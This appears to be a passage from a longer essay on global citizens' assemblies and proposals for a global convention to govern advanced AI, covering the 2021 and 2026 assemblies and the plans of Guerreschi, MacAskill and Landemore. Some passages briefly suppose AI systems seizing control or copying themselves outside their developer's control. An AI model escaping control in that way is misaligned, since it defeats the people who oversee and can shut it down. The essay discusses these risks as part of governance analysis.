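If everyone in the world heard the evidence on a proposal and then split evenly, a random assembly of a hundred people would usually show support somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent. The share in favour in a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of √(0.25/*n*), which is 0.05 for a hundred people, and about 95 per cent of samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure. A narrow vote is therefore weak evidence of how the whole world would vote. If 55 per cent of the world would favour the proposal, roughly one in seven random assemblies of a hundred would still have a majority against it.

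Large majorities are more informative. When 85 of a hundred members agree, the margin of error is only about seven points, so most people in the world would almost certainly agree too if they had gone through the same process. But these margins account only for chance in who was selected, not for any bias in how the hosts found people or in what the organisers told them.

Countries fare worse than opinions. The table shows what an unadjusted lottery for a hundred seats would do at today's populations.

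| Country | Share of world population | Expected members | Chance of having none |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 17.7% | 17.7 | practically zero |
| United States | 4.2% | 4.2 | 1.4% |
| Russia | 1.7% | 1.7 | 17% |
| Germany | 1.0% | 1.0 | 37% |
| Britain | 0.8% | 0.8 | 43% |
| Iceland | 0.005% | 0.005 | 99.5% |

The last column comes from raising the chance of missing a country in one draw to the power of 100. For a country with 1 per cent of the world's people, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The UN has 193 members, so with 100 seats at least 93 of them must go without one. Small island states together had only one member in 2021, although rising seas threaten some of them more than anywhere else.

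Enlarging the assembly to 300 members would reduce Germany's chance of having none to 5 per cent, and enlarging it to about 1,070 would reduce the margin of error on an even split to three percentage points. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* explains that the organisers keep to about a hundred members so that people can talk to one another. The 1,200 deputies of the French assembly of 1789 read out prepared speeches, which suggests the organisers are right.

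The assembly can represent the range of ordinary lives in the world in roughly the right proportions, so farmers, poor people and women get far more seats than they would at a diplomatic conference. It can also show how ordinary people's opinions change when they have time and information. But a German who did get a seat would not represent Germany as a delegate does, because German voters would not have chosen her and most would never learn her name. The assembly can speak for small countries or small minorities only by luck, and it cannot speak for governments, armies or companies.

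### Sixty-eight hours online

The hundred members of the 2021 assembly met by video for 68 hours between October and December. They considered how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The organisers paid everyone a stipend. Some members could not read, and many had no internet connection, so hosts arranged one near their homes, sometimes in the host's own house.

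English was the common language of the sessions. Hosts interpreted for members who needed it and translated the written materials. Notetakers used Google Translate to keep a record on a shared screen in each member's language. Members heard from experts in full sessions and then talked in small groups, each with a facilitator who followed a standard plan. A committee of nine advised on which experts to invite and what to include in the briefing booklet. The organisers paid their own staff by role, not location, so a facilitator in a poor country earned as much as one in a rich country.

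Anyone not chosen by lottery could still take part by running a community assembly with the same materials, and about 1,300 people in at least 41 countries did.

Members presented their People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth in Glasgow on 1 November 2021, at the start of COP26, the UN climate conference. They kept meeting after the conference, and Mellier and Wilson date the finished text to December. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Alok Sharma, the British minister who presided over COP26, endorsed the assembly.

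### What the evaluators found

Sixteen researchers from eleven universities, among them Nicole Curato, followed the 2021 assembly. They watched sessions, read transcripts, surveyed members and interviewed 63 people involved. De Pryck and colleagues, who belonged to the team, use its evidence to judge how inclusive the assembly was, how well people deliberated and what difference it made.

The results on inclusion were mixed. About 77 per cent of members came from the Global South (most of Africa, Asia and Latin America), close to its share of the world's population. But six of the ten main organisers were from Europe, and five of the nine advisory committee members were based in Europe or North America, while most facilitators and notetakers worked in the South. Members who were not native English speakers had to wait for an interpreter before they could answer, and many of them said they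 felt intimidated. Some women could not safely walk to a wi-fi connection for late-night sessions.

The attempt to include climate sceptics failed. Recruiters asked candidates whether climate change was "a global crisis", hoping to match the spread of answers in a UN survey. Many hosts struggled to find anyone who would say no, and the question did not translate well, so a "no" could mean several things. Climate sceptics' arguments did not come up in the discussions. This gap would be a more serious problem for an assembly that made binding rules, because it would have to enforce them on people whose views it had not heard.

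The most worrying finding concerned the quality of deliberation. Members learned a lot, but many saw the facilitators as teachers, seldom questioned the experts and often repeated the briefing text in other words. One facilitator recalled asking people what they thought or felt, without success. Time was short, and translation and broken connections used up some of it.

The organisers' choices also narrowed the discussion. Their materials mostly covered cutting emissions, with much less on adapting to a hotter climate, which matters more to many poor countries. The advisory committee chose to focus on the next five years, which may explain why assembly members discussed reducing overconsumption but not ending economic growth.

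Members were much happier than the evaluators. Mellier and Wilson report that 95 per cent agreed that other members respected what they said even when they disagreed. The share who felt they understood other people's concerns very well rose from 28 to 60 per cent. These answers are compatible with the evaluators' criticism, because people who avoid challenging one another will usually feel respected. A constituent assembly would need members who could stay on good terms through conflict, and the 2021 assembly hardly tested whether its members could do so.

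The 2021 assembly had very little influence, although one organiser had called it "a new operating system for global governance". De Pryck and colleagues suggest that success might have meant a group of states or campaigners endorsing the declaration, a new item on the conference agenda, or a formal decision. None of these happened. The declaration covered so many topics that its statements were rather generic and gave negotiators little to act on. The researchers found only 56 English-language online articles about the assembly in more than two years.

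Mellier and Wilson also accept that the effect on institutions was probably limited. In their survey, the share of members who felt they had a great deal of influence over the crisis rose by 17.6 percentage points. Members then became more pessimistic after watching governments negotiate at COP26, presumably because they better understood who was making the decisions.

### Food and climate in 2026

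The second assembly was better connected from the start. A coalition to support it formed in New York in 2024 with help from the Brazilian government, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *COP30* (2025). The assembly's 105 members came from about sixty countries and met for fourteen three-hour sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026, in groups arranged by time zone. That gave them 42 hours, compared with 68 for the first assembly, but their subject was narrower. They were asked what changes, "if any", people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change.

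The assembly's 105 members agreed on 22 calls to action, each with at least 85 per cent support, Rich Wilson reports in *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). The hardest call to settle concerned farm subsidies, most of which now reward large-scale production. Members wanted at least three-quarters of the money to reward sustainable practice. They also called for protecting forests and phasing down industrial animal farming. They rejected putting the main burden on shoppers and preferred binding standards, with penalties for companies and governments that profit from clearing forests.

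Brazil's role as a large food producer helped determine the topic. Brazil is also the world's largest beef exporter, and its government is very unlikely to have wanted a call to phase down industrial livestock, so the sponsor evidently did not dictate the answers.

Support for the position on forests and livestock rose by 29 percentage points during the assembly. That is about thirty people, including some from livestock-farming communities. Wilson writes that "nobody engineered that", and takes it as proof that people reach such conclusions on their own when they have time and evidence. The shift is too large to be noise, but the choice of evidence may have caused it as much as the members' own reasoning did. This is a serious possibility, since the 2021 assembly had deferential members and a narrow briefing. The organisers could test it by convening two assemblies on the same question,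 with a different committee choosing the experts for each. If both moved the same way, Wilson's reading would be much more convincing.

Another, less flattering explanation for the high level of agreement is that nobody was going to ratify the members' calls or carry them out. In Elster's terms, the members had no downstream constraint. Governments fight over farm subsidies because hundreds of billions of dollars a year depend on the result, but the members could redirect the money in principle without facing the farmers who would lose it.

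### The Citizens' Track and COP31

The organisers hoped to supply that missing connection through a Citizens' Track, a standing link between citizens' assemblies and the UN climate talks. Laurence Tubiana, a main architect of the 2015 Paris Agreement, first proposed it in a paper with the Iswe Foundation, where Wilson works. Brazil, which presided over COP30 in Belém, launched it there on 20 November 2025. According to the announcement, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making* (PR Newswire, 2025), citizens would have "a direct, formal role" in shaping climate policy. A COP30 official confirmed that the findings would go to the mid-year climate talks in Bonn. The first cycle was to involve more than 100,000 people, and the target for 2028 was a million.

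The press contact for this announcement worked at Iswe, so "formal" was probably the organisers' word. A COP presidency can launch an initiative and invite people to speak, but changing the rules of the negotiations requires the agreement of nearly 200 governments. The UN process admits outside organisations as observers, but *After Antalya* (Rekers and Rekers, 2026) points out that they can neither vote nor negotiate text. The organisers seem to know that they have further to go, since supporters in a later video, the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Why the COP process needs a Citizens' Track*, were still making the case for a formal track, with the assembly as a first step towards one.

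A COP presidency also lasts only a year. *People in the Lead*, the Global Citizens' Assembly's launch notice, mentioned an invitation to report back at COP31, but Turkey and Australia were in charge of that summit and had their own priorities. The ten themes of their action agenda, as listed by the oil and gas industry association Ipieca (2026), included food security but no citizens' track.

COP31 met in Antalya in November 2026 and ended two days late without its main political agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected the proposed Antalya Pact because it did not clearly commit governments to moving away from fossil fuels. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), Chatterjee and Kung mostly blame the EU and write that many developing countries would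 have accepted the pact despite its weakness on finance. The conference did adopt decisions on finance, adaptation, technology and help for workers affected by the transition, though both accounts describe them as limited or weak.

Governments never adopted a main political text at the conference, so the 22 calls gained no standing from one. It is unclear whether any delegation used them in the other negotiations. Gustin (2026) reports in *A Disappointing UN Climate Summit Concludes With Little Action on Food Systems* that there was little progress on food, the assembly's subject, despite high hopes on the first day. Even a decision that matched one of the calls would be weak evidence of influence unless governments clearly would not have taken it otherwise.

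The governments also failed to agree on how the climate talks should make decisions, and that item goes to next year's conference in Addis Ababa. A formal role for citizens might come up there, but it too would need consensus among the governments.

### From advice to a constitution

There is still a good case for global citizens' assemblies. De Pryck and colleagues conclude that the first one proved the idea feasible, which most experts had doubted, according to Mellier and Wilson. Politicians often say that voters would never accept a policy, but that excuse is harder to use when an assembly has shown that a cross-section of people accepted it after hearing the arguments. Governments also lose nothing by listening to an assembly, and holding one is cheap compared with any world election.

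Those are the advantages of an advisory body. National citizens' assemblies have had the most effect when someone with power asked for their advice and had a way to act on it. Irish citizens' assemblies recommended allowing same-sex marriage and abortion, parliament then wrote the constitutional amendments, and voters approved them in 2015 and 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on a national climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, but he rejected some of the 149 and weakened others, and the assembly could only complain that he had broken his promise. The global assembly of 2021 could not make even that complaint, because no government had promised it anything.

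A founding assembly needs a right to decide, and sortition supplies only part of one. It has an advantage Elster would appreciate, since people chosen by lot are unlikely to sit in the institutions they design and so have little reason to make a future parliament or president too strong. But they also have no voters to answer to, whereas voters can remove an elected delegate or her party at the next election if she agrees to something outrageous.

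Members chosen by lot also have no followers. Negretto and Sánchez Talanquer's evidence suggests that a constitution does more for democracy when rival groups had to agree to it, since each can then defend the bargain. If a Chinese and an American member of a citizens' assembly reach a bargain, neither can get anyone else to honour it.

The power of the organisers would matter much more in a founding assembly too. The delegates at Philadelphia and Paris soon disobeyed the authorities that had called them together, but they were experienced politicians who met in person for months and had supporters of their own. Disobedience would be much harder for a hundred strangers who met for three hours at a time on the organisers' video link, with the organisers' experts and facilitators. Venezuela's assembly took over the state, but the main danger here is that a small staff could end up writing the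 constitution while sincerely believing that humanity had done it.

The Canadian province of British Columbia gave a citizens' assembly real power but left the final decision to voters. In 2004 the province chose 160 people, nearly all by lot, to review its voting system. Before it knew what they would propose, the government promised to put their proposal to a referendum unchanged and to act on a yes vote. In 2005 almost 58 per cent of voters supported the new system, but it failed because the government had set a threshold of 60 per cent. Iceland's voters later backed a draft constitution, but their referendum was only advisory, so parliament could still decline to adopt it.

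A global assembly could draft founding rules on the same terms if those able to put the rules into force made that promise first. In British Columbia one government could make it, but a global assembly would need it from many governments, including the strongest. For rules on advanced AI, it would also need the promise from the companies that build it.

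## Proposals for a global convention on AI

Several people have proposed a global convention to write rules for AI, but nobody with power over AI has promised to put an assembly's rules into force. The proposals differ on who should call the convention. In October 2023, Rufo Guerreschi proposed in *Towards an Open Transnational Constituent Assembly for AI and Digital Communications* that a group of willing states call it. In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the United States do so. That August, the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, asked the AI companies to start the process and the UN to complete it.

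| | Guerreschi | MacAskill | Landemore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | Willing states, with help from non-governmental organisations | The United States | AI companies first, then governments and the UN |
| Who takes part | Delegates, under election rules that the states would agree | Delegates from the United States and from states that verifiably pause AI development | Users of AI products, then members of online, national and global assemblies |
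| How long | Two months | One month, which delegates could extend | Months for a first draft, years for the whole process |
| What they produce | Three new international organisations | A set of treaties | A statement of what AI should do and must never do |
| What binds anyone | Membership of the organisations | The treaties, which the United States might soon be able to ignore | Reputation, and the loss of benefits such as access to chips |

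### Sam Altman's dream scenario

Guerreschi and Landemore both took encouragement from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In March 2023, six days after the company released GPT-4, he described a "dream scenario" to the podcaster Lex Fridman, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Everyone on earth would meet to decide the limits on AI, in "something like the US Constitutional Convention". They would settle on overall rules that gave nobody exactly what they wanted, and developers would build those rules into their systems. Countries could then add their own rules, for example on free speech, and users could make their own choices within those rules.

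Altman immediately called this process "impractical as stated" and said he was looking for something close to it. Fridman asked whether OpenAI could leave the decision to the public. Altman said OpenAI could not simply give the job to the UN and accept whatever it decided, because the company would be responsible if the system broke and knew more than others about what was coming. Those are good reasons for a convention to hear evidence from OpenAI, but weaker reasons to give the company a say in the result, since a chemical manufacturer could make the same case to the legislators who regulate it.

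Sam Altman has given several descriptions of who would make decisions about AI. In The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*, Louise Liebeskind recalls that in 2016 he was reading Madison's notes on the Philadelphia convention and wanted much of the world to elect a governance board for AI. In a 2023 interview he imagined governments and trusted international institutions writing a "governing document". That November he told a reporter that AI could "just chat with everybody and get their actual preferences", as quoted in Perrigo's *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*. A year later he was still suggesting that AI could poll billions of people about their values, according to Confino's *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to 'love humanity'* (2024).

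In between, Fortune (2024) reported, he called for a US-led coalition to keep its lead in AI and set global norms. Most recently, on 30 November 2026, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the leading AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve.

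Altman could want company limits now and a worldwide process later without contradicting himself. But companies could agree on limits without asking anyone outside the industry, and he has never offered to be bound by a convention's decision.

### Guerreschi's assembly of willing states

Guerreschi, who leads a group called the Trustless Computing Association, took Altman "at his word". He described the podcast remark as a call to convene a global constituent assembly, which is more than Altman had said. Under Guerreschi's timetable, a conference in Geneva in March 2024 would start the process, a varied group of states would agree on election rules by the end of the year, and the assembly would sit in Geneva for two months in 2025.

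The assembly would found three organisations. One would run a shared laboratory to develop the most capable AI that people could still control, with the profits going to member states and their citizens. Another would enforce a worldwide ban on dangerous AI. The third would certify secure computer systems for controlling advanced AI and for confidential diplomacy.

To keep the assembly from becoming one bloc's project, Guerreschi proposed that the United States and China could join only if both agreed to. The same rule would apply to the G7, a group of rich democracies, and the G77, a large group of developing countries. The rule is fair, but it would let either great power keep the other out by refusing to join.

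By April 2024, the date of Guerreschi's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"*, the first summit had moved to June. He had also found a precedent in the Annapolis Convention of 1786, where delegates from only five American states called for the larger meeting at Philadelphia. Annapolis shows that a few states can start a larger process, but those few included Virginia, the largest state, which had called the meeting, as well as New York and Pennsylvania. An AI equivalent would need the United States or China from the beginning, whereas Guerreschi expected smaller countries to go first and the two powers to join later.

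To attract AI superpowers, he would give them substantially more voting weight. That is realistic, though it weakens his promise that all states could join on equal terms. He also accepted that a few key nations, companies and intelligence agencies might temporarily have to act first because the danger was so urgent. By the time an assembly met, that small group would already be running the controls, and the delegates would have to persuade it to give them up.

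No such assembly met in 2025. Guerreschi had argued that even a 1 per cent chance of success made the attempt worthwhile. This is hard to dispute if the alternative is doing nothing, but diplomats could instead spend the time on narrower agreements.

### MacAskill's month-long pause

Liebeskind doubts that any such meeting could work in time. She argues that people deliberate badly about problems they have not yet seen. As an example, she imagines Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, calling a summit in 1712 to decide how the world should use it. Queen Anne, Louis XIV and Peter the Great attend, along with a representative sample of peasants, but nobody can foresee the Industrial Revolution.

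MacAskill proposes to address this difficulty by waiting until the problem is visible. His convention would meet at the start of an intelligence explosion, when AI speeds up AI research so much that decades of technical progress happen in months or a few years. Experts would agree beforehand on signs to watch, such as AI test results, investment and economic data. A panel of leading experts would then decide when the explosion was beginning.

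The United States would have promised in advance to pause frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable systems, for one month from that point. It would host the convention during that month. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and took no aggressive action, such as stealing model weights, the numbers that make a trained AI system work.

MacAskill wants the panel to act before AI systems might seize control, and before one country is so powerful that the others can no longer threaten it. Before that point, rivals could still steal the leader's technology, refuse to supply essential equipment or, in the extreme, threaten nuclear retaliation. But the panel must also wait until politicians can see that something is happening and AI is good enough to help the delegates deliberate.

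The delegates would draft several treaties together, because many problems would arrive at about the same time and affect one another. The agenda could include limits on further AI development, rules for new weapons, ownership of resources in space, and the rights, if any, of AI systems that might be conscious. Delegates would also have to decide how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, since a ruler would no longer have to fear that they might refuse orders.

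MacAskill admits that the United States would probably still make the final decisions. He thinks giving other countries more power would make the plan much harder to adopt. He compares the plan with the founding of the UN, where countries gained membership partly as a reward for joining the war against the Axis, and the Americans wrote almost all of the Charter. This exaggerates the American role, since smaller countries won concessions at San Francisco. Those countries had some bargaining power because the Americans wanted them to join, whereas MacAskill's delegates would have bargaining power only while the United States still feared what they could do.

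MacAskill argues that the leading country would have reason to pause because doing so would reduce the risk of theft, interrupted supplies or a pre-emptive attack. He also expects political leaders to be uneasy about a change that could undermine their own position, and notes that ideology motivates them as well as national advantage. The United States would lose little by pausing for a month if it were well ahead, but he concedes that it might lose too much if its lead were only a few months.

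A harder objection is that the United States would soon be strong enough to ignore any treaties it had signed. MacAskill answers that it might keep its word anyway, and that the treaties could include guarantees, such as a rule that all further development must go through an international project. Such a guarantee is a much better answer because it would change who controls the technology. But the United States would find it harder to accept than the pause, because the pause would reduce its lead by only a month, while the guarantee would require it to give up the lead altogether.

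One month is also very short. Governments took far longer than that to negotiate each of the agreements MacAskill cites as evidence that international agreements can succeed: the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. Once signed, the trade agreement took more than eight months to enter into force, and the chemical weapons treaty took more than four years. At either speed, the AI treaties would not be in force when the pause ended.

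MacAskill notes that the convention could extend the pause, and expects that planning it would encourage governments to do much of the drafting beforehand. Early drafting would probably help, though the government with the most experts would arrive with the most complete draft, as Borgese did in Chicago. MacAskill also says the best alternative to a convention may be to write substantive rules as soon as possible.

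He also briefly suggests that AI researchers could form a union and pledge to stop work at the threshold unless the United States kept to the plan. They might help a convention as the Paris crowds helped the deputies in 1789, by making it risky for those in power to refuse. But their leverage would shrink as AI took over more of their work, so they would need to use it early.

The plan works best if the intelligence explosion takes several months or a few years, which MacAskill thinks most likely. If it took days, the delegates would arrive too late, and if it took decades, ordinary politics could deal with it. He published the idea as unfinished work and does not currently plan to pursue it further.

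### Landemore's three stages

Landemore would prefer years of in-person deliberation but fears there may not be enough time, so she proposes that AI companies start immediately by asking their users what they want from AI, what it must never do and who should govern it. OpenAI and Meta each report about a billion monthly users, and Google reports more than 900 million for its Gemini model. AI systems would combine the answers into a draft within months and show where regions disagreed.

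In the second stage, people would discuss the draft online, with AI facilitating. The third would consist of citizens' assemblies in every country, referendums where possible, and a concluding global assembly that could approve, amend or replace the earlier text. She wants the UN to convene this last assembly so that the process would not belong to the companies that started it. If time ran out, the first draft would still exist.

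An earlier proposal by Landemore, Sorota and Tang, *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way* (2023), gave the companies a smaller role. The UN would commission the whole process. A global assembly would write a "universal bill of rights" for AI, and local assemblies would turn it into policy.

Landemore calls the intended result a "global constitution for AI". AI companies already use the word "constitution" for documents that describe how a model should behave. A rule that AI must never help build a biological weapon would belong in such a document. A political constitution also establishes who makes decisions and how others can remove them, so it would include rules about who may inspect a company's models and who can dismiss the inspector. Her consultation does ask who should govern AI, but the text she describes would not by itself give anyone the authority to do so.

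She accepts that users of AI products may not represent humanity and that a draft based on their answers would have limited legitimacy. But she argues that every constitutional tradition people now accept began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men wrote most early democratic constitutions for men, and later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions.

The exclusions in the American constitution were corrected, but slowly. The United States abolished slavery only in 1865, after a civil war, and did not guarantee women the vote until 1920. Landemore wants the first stage because there may be only a few years to act. The American constitution also created a Congress, courts and elections through which excluded people and their allies could demand changes, whereas a statement of principles would create no such institutions.

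Women and enslaved people, who were left out in 1787, had no power to stop the Constitution from taking effect. But a consultation by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would miss most people in China, where the companies do not offer their chatbots, and China's government is the one best able to obstruct the result. Landemore invites Chinese companies to help, but their users would have to discuss who should govern AI on products that the Chinese government censors.

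Even a very large consultation could misrepresent world opinion if it heard only from users. Suppose 70 per cent of a billion users supported a rule, but only 40 per cent of the other 7.3 billion people did. World support would be about 44 per cent, while the consultation would show 70 per cent. Landemore also warns that the AI systems that summarise the answers have values of their own. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 models with survey answers from 88 countries and found some models more secular or individualistic than any of those countries. She suggests that using several models would leave a record of their disagreements, but a few companies would still control them all.

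Her text would have the same kind of force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but campaigners could cite it, and breaking it would do some harm to a government's reputation. The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration in 1948, and the two main treaties based on it did not take effect until 1976. Although that record is respectable for a declaration, a 28-year wait would be too slow for an emergency measure.

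For quicker results, Landemore relies on penalties. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals for chips and computing power. The threat might persuade a European government, but it would hardly worry the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

### What the companies did with public advice

Companies have already consulted the public about AI on a small scale. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for a chatbot from about 1,000 Americans. Anthropic trained an experimental model on them, and Landemore reports that in some areas its answers were less biased than those of a model trained on the company's own principles. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* concludes that the group's work with Anthropic and OpenAI showed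 democracy "can do a good job deciding how to govern AI". This work showed that ordinary people can write usable instructions for a chatbot, but the participants did not decide who may build one or when the builders should stop.

Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 it had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for. But the new constitution for Claude that the company published in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with comments from outside experts and the model itself.

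OpenAI gave $1 million to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test ways of collecting public views. Perrigo reported that it then set up an internal team to apply what the ten teams learned. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people how its models should behave and changed parts of its published rules in response. Landemore, who advised the grant programme, thinks all this amounted to very little for a company with OpenAI's reach.

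Meta's first Community Forum, run in 2022 with help from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in small online groups to discuss bullying in virtual reality. Two more, in 2023 and 2024, had over 1,000 participants each and dealt with AI chatbots, including what they should tell users about themselves and how long companies should keep data. In 2025 journalists obtained internal Meta guidelines that had allowed chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, a rule that a forum including parents seems very unlikely to have approved. In *Let the Public Govern AI*, Siu (2025), the Stanford lab's associate director, took the story as a reminder that small groups still set such rules behind closed doors.

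Each company chose the questions and could ignore the answers. A company would give up some power if it instead promised in advance to adopt the result on a limited set of rules, much as British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on its assembly's proposal.

Landemore and the legal philosopher John Tasioulas have made a stronger suggestion, that an assembly drawn from the whole world replace or join OpenAI's appointed directors. Democracy Without Borders' *Why Davos attendees should be backing a Global Citizens' Assembly*, which Landemore wrote with Rich Wilson, describes the idea. It also quotes Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who would rather let AI companies "define reasonable boundaries". Landemore and Wilson reply that profit gives the companies a conflict of interest.

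The conflict of interest is real, but giving board seats to people chosen by lottery might not solve it. In November 2023 OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, which they had the legal right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. A board chosen by lottery would have had the same legal power, but would probably have been even less able to use it effectively.

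### Joining talks that already exist

Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for a public say over data and AI, has looked for places where citizens could be heard without a new founding body. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) introduced five options:

- Regional panels could comment on scientific reports before an international summit and send delegates to it.
- An independent global assembly, with members chosen by lottery, could work alongside community assemblies that anyone could organise.
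- Local groups around the world could hold discussions on a common plan, and the organisers would combine the results in one report.
- Digital tools could gather and sort the opinions of very large numbers of people.
- Citizens' assemblies on other subjects could add AI to their agendas.

The panels held before a summit seem the most practical, because officials would already be gathering to discuss the same reports. The independent assembly would have more freedom to choose its subject but would have to find its own audience, as the climate assembly of 2021 did. None of the five proposals would give citizens the power to decide.

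Connected by Data is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign that has been preparing materials for community assemblies since the summer of 2026. It wants the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva to create "docking points", places on their agendas for evidence from public deliberation. The campaign argues that participation can break deadlock between governments and companies, according to its summary in the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*. The climate talks, its main model, are weak evidence for this because their own Citizens' Track did not prevent the failure at Antalya.

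### Which questions suit ordinary people

If inspectors discovered that an AI system had copied itself to a computer outside its developer's control, someone would have to work out how it happened, which takes technical skill and perhaps access to secrets that would help an attacker. Someone would also have to decide within hours whether to shut other systems down. A global citizens' assembly takes weeks and would be unsuited to either task.

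Before an emergency, a citizens' assembly could recommend who may order a shutdown, how long the order lasts without renewal, what officials must publish and which powers they may never use. Afterwards, another assembly could examine whether officials had stayed within those limits. Ordinary people are well able to judge these matters, which depend on how much risk they will accept and how much they trust officials with exceptional powers.

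Some decisions that look technical also depend on value judgements. MacAskill's panel of experts would have to declare an intelligence explosion without being certain that one had begun. Let *p* be the probability that it has, *F* the harm from a needless pause and *M* the harm from missing a real explosion. The panel should declare one when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If missing a real explosion would be nineteen times as bad as a needless pause, the panel should act at any probability above 5 per cent, but if the two mistakes would be equally bad, the probability should be above 50 per cent. Experts are best placed to estimate *p*, but they have no special authority on how bad each mistake would be. A citizens' assembly could discuss that in advance and give the panel its answer.

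*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, proposes a national council of 100 representative Americans who would serve for two years, after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool that included texts by the leading companies, rather than draft its own. This spares the members technical drafting, but it leaves much of the power with whoever fills the pool and prepares the training.

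Some scholars think the interest in citizens' assemblies has gone too far. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues for studying instead the lasting publics that shape how people act together, and how AI might affect them. Parties, unions and churches can keep pressing a demand after it first fails, whereas an assembly disbands. An assembly that set limits on emergency powers would need such groups to notice when officials broke those limits.

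### An assembly to set the pace

In September 2026, Landemore and Audrey Tang proposed a more ambitious task for citizens in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. They argue that an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments could slow the development of dangerously powerful AI. Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, had also helped write the 2023 proposal.

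Their argument compares AI development to a stag hunt, a situation in game theory named after a story by Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any hunter can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the others go hungry. Every hunter would prefer the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. The stag is a slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare is the advantage a company or country gets by racing ahead.

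An example with invented numbers shows how much trust a shared slowdown requires. Suppose slowing down is worth 10 to each of five companies if they all do it and nothing if any of them races, while racing is worth 6 whatever the others do. A company should slow down only if it sees more than a 60 per cent chance that all four rivals will too. If it thinks each rival has a 90 per cent chance of slowing down, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is about 66 per cent, so it should slow down. At 85 per cent each, the chance falls to about 52 per cent, so it should race.

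Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and countries need assurance more than a world regulator. Assurance requires a way to check what the others are doing and a witness everyone believes. Anthropic and OpenAI had just promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. But the companies hire those evaluators and set the risk thresholds, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results.

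This works only if every company and country would prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing while all the others slow down were worth 12, the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the others do. Reliable proof that the others had slowed down would then make cheating more tempting. Landemore and Tang think a lead might ruin everyone, including whoever holds it, but a government that expected its lead to be safe and permanent would disagree.

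Even in a true stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, a citizens' assembly would be an odd choice to verify compliance. Its independence might help it set a pace for AI development that no government or company had designed for its own advantage. But it would depend on experts to learn whether anyone was exceeding that pace, and the US and Chinese governments would each have to believe those experts over their own intelligence services.

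## Whether a convention could be given authority over advanced AI, and keep it

Inspectors would have to enter a company's data centres to check whether it was keeping to an agreed pace. A right of entry gives them fairly weak authority, because they can only report anything alarming they find. A world body that controlled advanced AI would also need to license the largest computing clusters, stop the training of new models and guard the weights of finished ones.

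| Power | The daily work | What a convention could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing large clusters | Deciding who may run the biggest groups of linked AI chips | The size above which a cluster needs a licence, and who may change it |
| Inspection | Visiting data centres and chip factories, reading logs, testing models | Where inspectors may go without warning, and what they must publish |
| Halting training | Ordering a developer to stop the computation that produces a new model | Who may give the order, how long it lasts and who hears appeals |
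| Custody of weights | Guarding the files and controlling who runs or copies them | Who holds them, and how many people must agree to a release |

A convention could do hardly any of the daily work itself. It could vote on a threshold for licences, and perhaps order one halt while it was sitting, but it would then disband, so it would have to assign all four powers to a standing body with engineers and guards. In Sieyès's terms, these are constituted powers, and an assembly that kept them would be governing, as Venezuela's did in 1999. The convention's own authority would therefore be indirect, and would last only as long as the standing body obeyed the convention's rules and the companies and states obeyed the standing body.

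Others already hold most of these powers. Companies keep the weights and decide when to train. The US government could probably take over much of this control without a new law. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers what would happen if the government brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual job a person can, into one project. It suggests the president could use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control essential supplies, which might in effect ban the largest training runs outside the project.

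A convention would therefore ask someone to give up power they already had. The closest precedent is the American offer in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority.

### The American plan of 1946

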